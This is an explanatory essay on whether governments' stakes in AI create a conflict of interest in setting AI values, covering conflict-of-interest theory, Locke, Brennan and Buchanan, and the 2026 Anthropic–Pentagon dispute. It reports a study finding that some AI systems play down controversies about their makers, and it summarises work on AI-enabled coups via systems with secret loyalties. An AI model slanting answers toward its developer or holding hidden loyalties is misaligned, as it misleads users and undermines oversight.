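# Governments' own stakes in AI as a conflict of interest in setting AI values

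## What a conflict of interest is and how governments are involved in AI

Governments write the laws on artificial intelligence (AI). They also buy AI systems, use them in their armies and police forces, put public money into the companies that make them and, in some countries, build them. A ministry might buy AI for surveillance and also help write the rule on whether AI may assist surveillance. Its officials would have to weigh public safety against privacy, but a strict rule would also deprive the ministry of a tool it had already paid for.

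That ministry has a conflict of interest because it must judge on behalf of others and has another interest that could distort its judgment. Critics often make this complaint about AI companies, which profit more from some answers about how AI should behave than from others. It is less settled whether the complaint also applies to governments, and whether it should keep them from deciding.

### Setting AI values

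Setting AI values means deciding what AI systems should aim at, refuse and say. Much of this happens through laws, purchase contracts and documents written by developers. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans some uses, including "social scoring", which means rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models (the systems behind chatbots) that meet a standard of ideological neutrality, and to write that condition into their contracts. China's 2023 measures on generative AI set rules for training data and require the output to uphold "core socialist values". The US developer Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave and which principles take priority when they conflict.

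Someone who decides in this way what is good for people as a whole acts as an interpreter of humanity's interests. The usual argument that companies are unfit for the job has four steps:

1. What a widely used AI system refuses or recommends affects a great many people who had no part in designing it.
2. Somebody therefore has to decide on their behalf.
3. A company earns more from some decisions than from others. A model that keeps its users talking may bring in more money than one that sends them to bed.
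4. A party that gains from one answer should not be the one to give it.

The argument doesn't depend on the stake being money, so a critic can apply it to a government by replacing the company's revenue with a surveillance programme. Its most important step is the fourth, which is based on the old maxim that no one should be a judge in their own cause. Peters, in *Conflict of interest as a cross-cutting problem of governance*, counts this maxim among the ancient principles behind the modern term. The fourth step also goes straight from a party having a stake to disqualifying it from the decision. People who write conflict-of-interest rules for a living are usually slower to disqualify a party.

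### What counts as a conflict

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from a medical journal article by Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard (*Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, 1993). It describes a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A secondary interest is any other interest that might distort the decision.

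The US Institute of Medicine adopted a close variant in its 2009 report. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the chapter that sets out the concept, describes circumstances that create "a risk" of undue influence. It counts professional ambition and favours to friends among the secondary interests, and treats most secondary interests as legitimate within limits. Rules tend to single out money only because it is easier to measure. This broader scope matters for governments, whose stakes in AI are often not financial.

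Michael Davis, a philosopher of professional ethics, defines a conflict of interest in terms of judgment. In the definition that Peters cites, a person has a conflict when some interest of theirs "has a tendency to interfere with the proper exercise of his judgement" on another's behalf. Someone who is judging only for themselves has no conflict. In *Commentary On Taking a Position of Influence*, Davis considers an engineer who is asked to sit on a committee awarding grants while applying for one. The engineer may mark the rival proposals down, or may try so hard to be fair that they mark them too kindly. "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve," Davis writes. By the same logic, a stake in surveillance makes a ministry's judgment less reliable, and the ministry could end up too strict if it were anxious to appear impartial.

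A conflict of interest creates a risk of distortion but does not prove that any has occurred. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, argues that the conflict exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, and that giving way is a separate and worse offence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, makes the same distinction for public officials. Its *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* classify a private interest that has actually corrupted a decision as misconduct or abuse of office.

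Showing that a government has a stake in AI does not show that its rules are bad. A government also cannot disprove a conflict of interest by pointing to its good record or good intentions. Harsha reports in *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest* that Archon Fung and Thompson call this defence the "honesty claim" and reject it partly because officials can deceive themselves about their own motives.

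The National Academies committee argued that judging the decisions themselves is not enough, because most of the people a decision affects cannot assess it, and those who can may manage to do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on each side, so it matters a great deal whether people can trust whoever made them. Motives are no easier to check, and the committee thought the motives behind institutional decisions were even harder to discern.

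Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. According to Thompson, undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is larger, the relationship behind it is longer and closer, and the decision-maker has more discretion. The harm is greater when the primary interest is more important and the consequences reach further, and smaller when independent people can review the decision. A security ministry's conflict looks serious by most of these criteria. Its need for surveillance tools lasts for decades, its officials have wide discretion, and secrecy and the exemptions for security uses in several AI laws keep independent reviewers out.

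### Officials, agencies and states

A government can have a conflict of interest at three levels, and people who argue about the subject often slide from one to another.

Conflict-of-interest rules deal mostly with officials' private interests, such as owning shares in an AI company or hoping for a job there. The OECD defines a conflict of interest in the public service as one between an official's public duty and "private-capacity interests", which include family ties and outside affiliations as well as money. An official who has no such interests and simply wants the ministry's programme to succeed has no conflict under that definition.

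An agency's mission and budget may depend on how it decides a question. Peters calls this wearing two hats, and regards the separation of powers as a safeguard against it. The best-documented parallels come from hospitals and universities. The National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* describes the case of Jesse Gelsinger, who died in 1999 in a gene-transfer trial run by a research institute of the University of Pennsylvania. The university and several of its officials had financial interests in the company that developed the treatment, and the company contributed $25 million to the institute's annual budget. Investigators later questioned how well the university had overseen the study. Yet the 1995 US rules on conflicts of interest in federally funded health research deliberately left out institutions and covered only individuals. In a later survey of medical schools and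 teaching hospitals, 38 percent of respondents had a policy on the institution's own financial interests. The National Academies committee found no systematic research on institutional conflicts or on what such policies achieve, so applying the lesson to ministries relies on cases and analogy.

The state itself may have an interest that differs from humanity's. Even if every official is honest and every agency keeps to its mandate, the government may still want AI that favours its own army or exporters, and people elsewhere may be worse off for it. It is not clear that this is a conflict of interest. The National Academies committee used a separate term, conflict of obligation, for cases where both interests could plausibly be primary, as when a doctor must choose between a patient's confidentiality and the safety of someone the patient might infect. A government's duty to its own citizens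 is hardly a private interest. Peters, however, considers serving two principals (the people on whose behalf one decides) a conflict of interest in itself, because neither can be sure of being well served.

Whether national advantage is a secondary interest depends on whom the government is judging for. When a parliament sets limits for its own police, the citizens are the principal and their security is part of the primary interest. When a government shapes a model that people use all over the world, and justifies its choices by the good of humanity, national advantage starts to look like a secondary interest. There are precedents for treating it as one. The European Commission's code for its staff, which Peters quotes, forbids them to be guided by "personal or national interest", and the United Nations Charter bars UN staff from taking instructions from any government. But these rules bind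 people who work for international bodies, whereas a minister who writes AI policy at home normally has a duty to serve the national interest.

Governments exist to reconcile opposed interests, and Peters warns that if every act of balancing were a conflict of interest, the concept would explain nothing. The ministry in the opening example has a conflict of interest because it has a programme of its own to protect, not because it weighs safety against privacy. But even a genuine public interest can be the wrong basis for a particular decision. Police in Zurich once stopped shopkeepers from selling takeaway alcohol during a football match, for fear of hooligans. A court found the ban unlawful because keeping order in the street had too little to do with the purpose of the licensing law the police had used.

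Lawmakers have practical reasons for concentrating on private holdings. Shares and fees are easy to count, and an official can sell the shares or let a colleague decide. A defence ministry cannot sell its interest in defence, and the most senior officials may have no colleague to hand a decision to. The main US federal law on conflicts of interest exempts the president and vice-president, as Fung notes in an article reprinted by Katie Couric Media as *What are Conflicts of Interest and What Can Be Done About Them?*. He also recalls Charles Wilson, a former head of General Motors nominated for US defense secretary in the 1950s, who told senators he had long thought that what was good for the country was good for General Motors, "and vice versa". A government that assumes its own interest and humanity's are the same is making Wilson's claim on a larger scale. The question about AI values mostly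 concerns agencies and states, where the existing rules help least.

### From disclosure to disqualification

Thompson sorts the remedies into disclosure, management and prohibition, and would match their severity to that of the conflict.

Disclosure is the mildest remedy for a conflict of interest and often the weakest, because people may learn of a conflict and have no way to act on it. It can also backfire. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* describes research in which advisers who had disclosed a stake felt freer to give biased advice, since their clients "have been warned".

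Managing a conflict of interest covers everything between disclosing it and removing the person who has it. The OECD lists selling the interest, putting it in a blind trust, restricting access to information, moving the official to other duties, and recusal (stepping aside from a particular decision). Institutions usually manage their conflicts by separating the people who make the money from those who make the judgment, and by asking an outside body to review the work. Thompson adds that managing a conflict without sustained and independent oversight amounts to permitting it.

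Prohibition is disqualification in the strict sense, and it too can be partial. A researcher who holds the patent on a drug might advise on the dosage without leading the trial. American medical schools and universities have recommended that research on human subjects not be done at an institution with a financial stake in the result unless the institution makes a compelling case for it. Strict rules also have drawbacks. Harsha cites Fung and Thompson's example of an education economist who could not work on federal student loan policy because she, like tens of millions of Americans, still owed money on a student loan.

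Davis lets the principal decide how to respond to a conflict of interest. A client who knows about the conflict may prefer to keep the adviser and take precautions. This works for an engineer with an employer, but no institution can give or refuse informed consent to a government on humanity's behalf, so any remedy for a state's conflict has to work without such an institution.

### Four roles of government in AI

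Governments have stakes in AI because of what they do with it, and four roles matter most here.

Some governments develop AI themselves. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, builds the Falcon family of language models. Many more governments use AI for military and intelligence work. US forces use Maven, software that picks out possible targets in drone and satellite images, and NATO bought a version of it in 2025.

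Governments also carry out surveillance. In August 2025 the British Home Office announced that seven police forces would get ten new vans fitted with live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In December it opened a consultation on the law that should govern the technology. This puts it in nearly the same position as the ministry in the opening example.

The remaining role of governments is as industrial sponsors. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* gives India as one of many examples. The Indian government is backing a domestic AI chip, subsidising access to computing power, and applying local-content rules when it buys that power. Some governments go further and take shares in companies.

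Governments hold these roles while also regulating AI. Kuziemski and Misuraca (2020), in *AI governance in the public sector*, call the result a "tragic double bind", in which public bodies must protect citizens from harmful algorithms but are also tempted to use the same algorithms to become more efficient.

National AI strategies give some idea of how governments combine investing in AI with regulating it. In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) coded 1,829 measures from the strategies of 22 countries and the European Union. They found 816 direct public investments and 158 direct regulations, a ratio of about five to one. Even some of the regulations were meant to help the industry, such as immigration rules to attract skilled workers.

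Djeffal and colleagues then compared each strategy with four ideal types. Thirteen strategies resembled an "entrepreneurial state", which invests in and advances the technology, and thirteen resembled a "regulatory state", which sets binding rules and creates oversight bodies. Ten strategies, including those of China, Germany and South Korea, fell into both groups. The US strategy was closer to the two types that leave more to markets and to self-regulation. The researchers read the overlap as a sign that many governments want to be both protector and producer, but did not treat it as a conflict of interest.

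The counts are an imperfect measure of government involvement because one law can matter more than fifty grants, and a strategy describes what a government plans, not what it did. All of these strategies also predate the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The coding scheme has no category for using AI to fight or spy, so the counts barely capture two of the four roles.

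## The view that governments are disqualified as companies are

If a stake in the answer makes AI companies unfit to decide what AI should value, it seems to make governments unfit too. Set out in steps, this parity argument runs:

1. A secondary interest in the answer to a question disqualifies a party from answering it on humanity's behalf.
2. AI companies have such an interest in what AI should value.
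3. Governments have one as well, and theirs is at least as strong.
4. The rule that disqualifies companies therefore disqualifies governments.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting at least one of them. Parts of the argument come from a seventeenth-century philosopher, two economists, the head of an AI company and three researchers who study coups, none of whom wanted governments to stop governing.

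Few people dispute the second premise. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them, which suggests that a company's interests can affect what its model tells people. The study also found no direct discussion of conflicts of interest in what some developers say about their models' neutrality.

The third premise needs more support, because governments are supposed to serve the public. In *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, the campaign group Privacy International argues that governments are turning from regulators of AI into its customers and business partners. It compares this to how they once subsidised oil, coal and tobacco, often harming their own citizens. Holders of the view can add that a government's stake goes beyond money. A company that gets its model's values wrong may lose sales, but a government may risk losing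 a war or its hold on power. People who dislike a chatbot can also switch to another more easily than they can change which police force they live under.

### Locke on rulers who judge their own cause

The oldest source of the argument is the second of John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1690). Locke starts from a "state of nature", in which people live without a common authority and each of them may punish wrongs. He expects the objection that people will be too lenient with themselves and their friends and too harsh with everyone else, and that God must have appointed government to restrain them. Locke agrees that government is the remedy, but points out that "absolute monarchs are but men". He argues that a man who has wronged his brother will hardly condemn himself for it, and sees no reason to expect a monarch to judge himself more fairly.

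An absolute ruler both makes the law and carries it out, so a subject he injures has nobody to appeal to. Locke considers this worse than having no government at all, because in the state of nature the victim could at least judge his own rights and defend them. A ruler's subject may do neither, and he faces a man "corrupted with flattery, and armed with power".

Locke argued that absolute rulers can keep order and provide courts for their subjects out of self-interest, just as a farmer stops his animals from hurting one another because they work for his profit. He wrote that people who want laws between subjects but none over the ruler are guarding against polecats and foxes while being "content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions". The same reasoning applies to a government that regulates companies' chatbots strictly and fairly, because its conduct in disputes between other people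 is little evidence of how it will judge its own use of surveillance.

Yet Locke did not think having a stake disqualifies a ruler. He wanted lawmaking to rest with "collective bodies of men", whose members would have to obey the laws they passed. His test was whether an injured person could appeal to someone with the authority to decide. A police force that answers to independent courts passes this test, and an agency that works in secret may fail it.

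The test is harder for a government to pass when its decisions affect people in other countries. Locke observed that the rulers of independent countries are still in the state of nature with one another, since no judge has authority over them all. If a government shapes the values of a model that people use worldwide, most of those people cannot vote that government out or take it to court. Locke's reasoning is therefore a stronger objection to a government that claims to speak for humanity than to one that makes rules for its own citizens.

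Locke himself was a partisan. He had worked for the Earl of Shaftesbury, who led the opposition to Charles II, and after the revolution of 1688 he published the *Treatises*, his attack on absolute monarchy, in support of the new king.

### Brennan and Buchanan on self-interested governments

*The Power to Tax* (1980), by Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, turned Locke's point about monarchs into a general assumption about governments. Economists writing about taxation had usually assumed that policymakers wanted only to do good, while taxpayers were self-interested. Brennan and Buchanan thought that a theory should give both the same motives, a principle Brennan later called "motivational symmetry". They combined this with the usual assumption that policymakers have wide discretion, and so modeled government as behaving like a monopolist that collects as much revenue as it can.

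The model is simple. Suppose a rule makes the government spend a share α of its revenue R on services that the public wants. The surplus left for its own purposes is

S = (1 − α)R.

With α fixed below 1, the government can increase its surplus only by collecting more revenue, so it raises taxes until higher rates would bring in less. Taxpayers would like α to be 1, but the two economists doubted that any rule could keep it there.

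They also doubted that elections would be enough. In one of their examples, three voters share $300 and the first party promises each of them $100. A second party can promise two of the voters $101 each and the third nothing. It wins by two votes to one and keeps $98 for itself.

Brennan and Buchanan meant this mainly as a precaution, not as a description of how governments behave. They compared it to preparing for a flood that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening in any year. People write constitutions without knowing who will hold office under them, so it makes sense to guard against the worst outcomes. Brennan added in 1998 that a rule is pointless if all it does is stop wholly benevolent people from doing good.

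The symmetry is the useful part for the parity argument because it rules out assuming that a company pursues profit while a ministry pursues the public good, unless somebody can say what makes the ministry's officials different. But symmetry is a starting assumption of the theory, and the book does not establish that it is true. People with the same motives also behave differently under different constraints, so courts or elections may still restrain a ministry better than markets restrain a company. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a security service wants from AI.

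*The Power to Tax* proposes a constitutional limit on which taxes a government may levy and how, but still leaves the taxing to the government. Apolte (2007), in *Why Brennan and Buchanan are wrong (after all)*, credits the book with exposing a weakness in the traditional theory, but concludes that an old dilemma remains unsolved: a government strong enough to protect its citizens' property is also strong enough to take it. A constitutional limit on how governments use AI would face the same difficulty if only the government could enforce it.

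Brennan and Buchanan had motives too, by their own principle. They thanked two funders: the Olin Foundation, which supported free-market scholarship, and the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. The National Science Foundation's grant is hard to explain if governments pay only for what increases their revenue.

### AI as a means of seizing power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the third premise a more alarming form. It argues that AI could let a small group seize power even in a country with strong institutions. Coup plotters have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems did that work, the plotters would have fewer people to persuade. The paper warns about systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups that have the most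 powerful systems to themselves. The plotters could be heads of state or executives of an AI company, and in either case the danger comes from their control over AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) relies on a related point about repression: even totalitarian states have needed human beings to staff their security services.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, ranks those who might use AI to seize or entrench power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. He admits that it is "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company", but notes that companies have the expertise, the data centres and daily contact with millions of users. He writes that they mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state".

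Amodei supports arming democracies with AI but thinks they could turn it on their own people. For example, he thinks the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution. In the past nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out how loyal each citizen was. He also argues that the boom in data centres has tied technology companies' financial interests to the government's political interests, which can create "perverse incentives" on both sides.

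The ranking deserves some suspicion, since it comes from a company head and puts companies at the bottom. Amodei chose the actors to worry about by their access to AI, their political power and their history of repression, and states will usually score higher than companies on the last two. He also has a large stake in the matter, because Anthropic sells AI to the US defence and intelligence agencies and has fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and the limits on chip sales to China that he recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* criticises him for treating the commercial race as an outside force when leaders like him choose to take part in it. None of this refutes his argument about governments, but readers need reasons for the ranking that don't depend on trusting him.

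Davidson has less to gain than a chief executive, although researchers do benefit when people consider their subject important. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Daniel Filan introduces him as a senior research fellow at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy whose work covers coups and the speed of AI progress.

The coup argument is too narrow to fully support the parity argument, because a government can be too dangerous to hold a certain power without being biased on every question connected with it. The coup argument gives good reasons to stop a president from controlling an automated army alone, but much weaker reasons to think that a health ministry would misjudge how a chatbot should answer questions about medicines.

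### If any stake disqualifies

The first premise is the hardest to defend. Read literally, it excludes everyone, including judges and professors, because everyone has a stake in AI. Workers may lose their jobs to it, patients may owe their lives to it, and anyone with a pension may own shares in the companies that build it. An AI model still has to behave in some way, so a rule against interested parties would leave the decision with the developers, the companies it was first aimed at. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has argued more broadly that the ban on judging one's own cause should not be treated as absolute.

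The alternative is to say that only some stakes disqualify. The difficulty then is to find a test that companies and governments both fail.

A test of financial gain would disqualify companies but not most ministries. A test based on the size of the stake would disqualify the largest AI developers and the great powers, but perhaps not a small company or the government of a country with no AI industry and little use for military AI. Companies may even do better than governments on Locke's test, which is whether the injured party can appeal to anyone. Courts can hear claims against a company and regulators can fine it, while a government's secret surveillance programme may never come before an independent judge.

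Thompson's graded remedies cause a different problem for the argument, because they might let a party with a serious stake keep deciding under strict oversight. Companies could ask for this treatment as well as governments. Anthropic already has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, which Amodei offers as one example of how AI companies can divide power. The trust may or may not be strong enough, but a critic who accepts oversight as a remedy for governments' conflicts of interest cannot refuse it to companies merely because they have a stake.

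The parity argument therefore works best as a demand for consistency. Anyone who wants to exclude companies solely because they have a stake has to exclude governments too. Justifying the exclusion of companies alone requires naming a further difference, such as elections or a legal duty to the public, and showing that it makes governments better judges.

### Narrower versions of the view

Some people who distrust governments avoid the dilemma by disqualifying them only on subjects where the state is itself a party. Amodei calls using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate". In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, stopping agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk from private companies, and giving people who face government action a right to AI at least as capable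 as the government's.

In the same essay, Amodei proposes letting the government block the release of dangerous models after outside testing. He confines this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also asks for protection against political favouritism. On this view, the state has too great a stake in domestic surveillance to decide freely about it, but is fit to decide whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

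This resembles recusal, and it is more plausible than a general ban because a government's stake in surveillance is little evidence about its judgment on other matters. But the boundary is hard to draw. A government that breaks into foreign computer networks has its own interest in how well AI models can hack, and cyberattacks are on Amodei's list. The legislature that would have to write the limits on surveillance is also part of the state.

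Others would keep governments involved but spread the decision among more people. Davidson and his co-authors want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself. Amodei writes that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and suggests that a court or a legal review panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. This approach disqualifies nobody for having a stake, since it aims to prevent anyone from deciding alone. It works only if the people making the decision don't all have the same interest. Brennan and Buchanan, writing about taxation, warned that two rival parties can find it easy to collude against the voters, much as two firms can collude against their customers.

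Another answer is to ask citizens, for instance through assemblies. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) proposes "Public Constitutional AI", in which the public would help write the principles that AI systems follow. Citizens have stakes too, but these often conflict with each other, and most citizens have no surveillance programme or product to protect. However, a government or a company will usually still have to choose the questions put to citizens and train a model on their answers.

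## The view that governments may decide despite their stakes

Many people reject the parity argument's assumption that a party with a stake in a question should not answer it for other people. Litigants expect a judge to be disinterested, but people don't generally expect this of a parliament, whose members vote on taxes they will pay too. On this view, a parliament may decide because someone authorised it to, regardless of its stakes.

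Defenders of governments' authority to decide on AI values disagree about where that authority comes from. In democracies, they usually say it comes from the voters. The Chinese government appeals to the equal standing of states in international law, which doesn't depend on how a state chooses its rulers.

### Authority from elections

American officials made the democratic case repeatedly in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations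 and people comply. He said that a company that adds rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed" is making policy, which he called "not democratic".

Defense secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a post that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reproduces the post. In April, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain its use of AI, as Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) added that private firms had supplied the military with radar, jet engines and GPS without a veto over their use.

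Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, quotes Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, as saying that anyone who wants defence companies to set limits beyond the law is really asking for a "corporatocracy". In a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Luckey also argued that an exception for "defensive" autonomous weapons is less simple than it sounds, because somebody has to decide what counts as defence when, for example, a carrier group is stationed off the coast of a country that regards it as a threat. He wants that decision made by somebody voters can remove.

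In his Stratechery essay, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (not the Dennis Thompson who defined conflicts of interest) asks what standard should settle which uses of AI are allowed, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. He concedes that the National Security Agency has been "aggressive and creative" in reading surveillance law, and that many safeguards against surveillance were just the effort it used to take. But his remedy is new law and stronger oversight, because Amodei is neither elected nor accountable to the public.

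Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar argument when he answered questions on X about the company's own agreement with the department, which it had just signed. In the answers collected in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*, he wrote that unelected company leaders should not have as much power as an elected government. He said OpenAI would switch its models off if the department broke the rules, but not because it disagreed with a lawful military decision, and wrote, "We trust their authority."

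Most of these people had something to gain. The officials wanted the models without restrictions, Luckey sells to the military, and Altman was defending a deal he had just made, which OpenAI said was worth only a few million dollars. By their own reasoning, that doesn't disqualify them from having an opinion.

### Why a stake might not matter

One answer to the charge of a conflict of interest is that the stake belongs to the public. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, presents the CIA's interest in AI as a matter of "the national security of our people". If citizens want protection and the agency wants better tools for protecting them, then the agency and the public want the same thing, and the agency has no secondary interest that could distort its decisions.

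This argument works better for some uses of AI than for others. When an army shoots down missiles aimed at its own cities, its interest and the public's are hard to tell apart. When an agency watches its own citizens, they want both to be safe and to be left alone, but the agency's job is only to keep them safe. In his speech, Ratcliffe also says the CIA must remain the best intelligence agency if the United States is to be "the dominant superpower in the world". That is a different aim from keeping Americans safe, and only some of them share it.

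In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people who live together need common rules but disagree about what justice requires. Each person's judgment also leans towards their own interests, often without their noticing, so nobody can claim to be the neutral party who should decide for the rest. Christiano concludes that an equal vote is the way to settle such disagreements that lets everyone see that they count as equals, and that anyone who then overrides the result treats their own judgment as superior to everyone else's.

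In Christiano's argument, bias is the reason for having democracy. Objecting that voters and their representatives have stakes in AI therefore only restates one of its premises. This is a serious problem for the parity argument, which assumes that having a stake counts against having authority.

But Christiano's theory doesn't justify everything governments do. In an earlier book, *The Rule of the Many* (1996), he argues that citizens should choose society's aims and officials should find the means. This arrangement fails if officials pursue their own aims, so an agency's stake in its programmes matters even if voters' stakes don't. He also holds that a democratic majority loses its authority when it takes away some citizens' votes or basic liberties. Mass surveillance that frightened people out of organising against the government might well take away a basic liberty.

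The duty he defends is also a duty to obey the law, and Anthropic broke no law by declining to sell a service on the department's terms. Luckey's claim that companies should not go beyond the law in choosing whom to work with needs further argument, because citizens who accept the outcome of an election can normally still turn down a job.

### What an election authorises

Hegseth, Michael and Ellis are unelected officials who answer to an elected president. Most governments work this way, but that leaves open which part of the government should set the limits. Castro (2026) distinguishes three candidates in the Pentagon's case: the executive, private companies, and Congress with the wider democratic process. In their arguments, the officials tend to merge the executive with Congress and the democratic process. Michael appealed to what Congress had passed, but the demand that AI suppliers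 accept "any lawful use" came from a memorandum that Hegseth issued in January 2026.

A practice may also be lawful only because no legislator has considered it. In a statement that Stratechery quotes, Amodei pointed out that the government may buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. Michael had told reporters earlier that month that the country already has "a robust set of laws about surveillance", made through the democratic process. Defenders can add that Congress may change those laws at any time and that Anthropic is free to lobby it. That is a fair answer if Congress and the voters know enough about what the agencies are doing to object.

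In *Power and AI*, the philosopher Seth Lazar asks three questions about anyone who exercises power through AI: what they use it for, how they use it, and who they are. An election helps answer the third question, but it doesn't show that the purpose is good or the procedure fair. A properly elected government may therefore use its authority badly, and a company may still be the wrong party to decide even if its aims are admirable and its procedures careful.

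Lazar also argues, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, that the public must be able to tell whether those in power use that power legitimately and with proper authority. Intelligence agencies are badly placed to meet this condition. When Ellis mentioned in a speech that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, Defense One called the speech a "rare public glimpse" of how the agency uses AI. Voters can't authorise or punish uses of AI they don't know about. How well they control the publicly known uses is a separate empirical question.

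The officials mostly talked about who decides what the military does with a model it has bought. Setting a model's values affects more than military use. Michael moved towards this broader issue when he complained on CNBC about a company's policy preferences being "baked into the model through its constitution", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. A department can reasonably refuse to buy a model whose values it dislikes, but it doesn't follow that the department may decide what the same model tells a student or a nurse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) made a similar distinction, finding that the department could choose its AI supplier but that the penalties the government had imposed on Anthropic were unlawful.

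Altman's position shows how hard it is to leave one kind of decision to the government and keep the other. OpenAI said it still controlled how it trained its models and which requests they refused. According to Semafor, Altman also pledged not to conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. In the same exchange, he wrote that he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government. But an executive who would refuse a legal request on constitutional grounds is interpreting the Constitution for himself, which is much of what Anthropic's critics objected to.

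The government wants to remove some of this independence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the central requirement of a US national security memorandum on AI is that no company be able to disable or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a requirement would make it hard for Altman to keep his promise to switch off OpenAI's models if the department broke the rules.

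### People who had no vote

Americans make up about four percent of the world's population. An American election gives the US government authority over everyone else only if a government can get authority over people from an election in which they had no vote.

Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff* (2026) reports that Altman told employees they might think the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela invasion was bad, but that operational decisions belonged to the Pentagon. Employees who were US citizens could at least vote in the next election, while Iranians and Venezuelans could not.

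On war, the officials' defenders can reasonably reply that every foreign policy affects foreigners and that no country asks an enemy's permission to defend itself. But this reply covers only what a government does for its own people. Defending his country gives a general a reason to want a certain kind of AI, but it gives people in other countries no reason to accept that AI as theirs.

The company's limits gave foreigners little protection either. Breaking Defense noted that Anthropic's general usage policy forbade tracking "a person's" location or communications without consent, whatever their nationality. The terms for the department were looser. They permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, and the surveillance limit Anthropic refused to drop covered only Americans.

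Christiano himself limits democratic authority to people who share what he calls a common world. In a common world, nearly all of each person's fundamental interests depend on the same set of arrangements, so everyone has roughly as much at stake and equal votes make sense. He doubts that the world's population shares such a world. In a 2010 essay on international institutions, he favors fair agreements, made between states that represent their people, over a global democracy.

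It is also unclear which elected government a worldwide company should obey. Altman said that governments should be more powerful than companies, and Gizmodo replied that he could only mean Donald Trump's government, since OpenAI was unlikely to follow the agenda of any liberal democracy that disagreed with the US government. One possible answer is that each government decides only for its own territory, which leads to the argument from sovereignty.

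### Authority from sovereignty

The United Nations Charter (1945) opens with "We the peoples", but its preamble ends with governments agreeing to the text through their representatives. Article 2 bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". The Charter doesn't require a member to hold elections. For most purposes in international law, a state represents its people, and whoever governs the state acts on its behalf.

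China has based its AI proposals on this principle. Its Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also holds that suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and obey local law, and that nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social order. The Initiative calls for a larger voice for developing countries and for UN discussions about an international body to govern AI. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, again lists respect for sovereignty among its principles and gives the UN a central role.

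The sovereign view draws on the history of colonial rule, so it is more than an excuse for autocrats. Colonial powers often claimed to understand their subjects' interests better than the subjects did. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a lack of political or educational "preparedness" should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. From this standpoint, an American company or agency that decides what a chatbot should tell Kenyans about politics resembles those colonial powers. If only elected governments could set AI values, somebody would also have to decide which elections were good enough, and the countries best placed to do that have large stakes in AI themselves.

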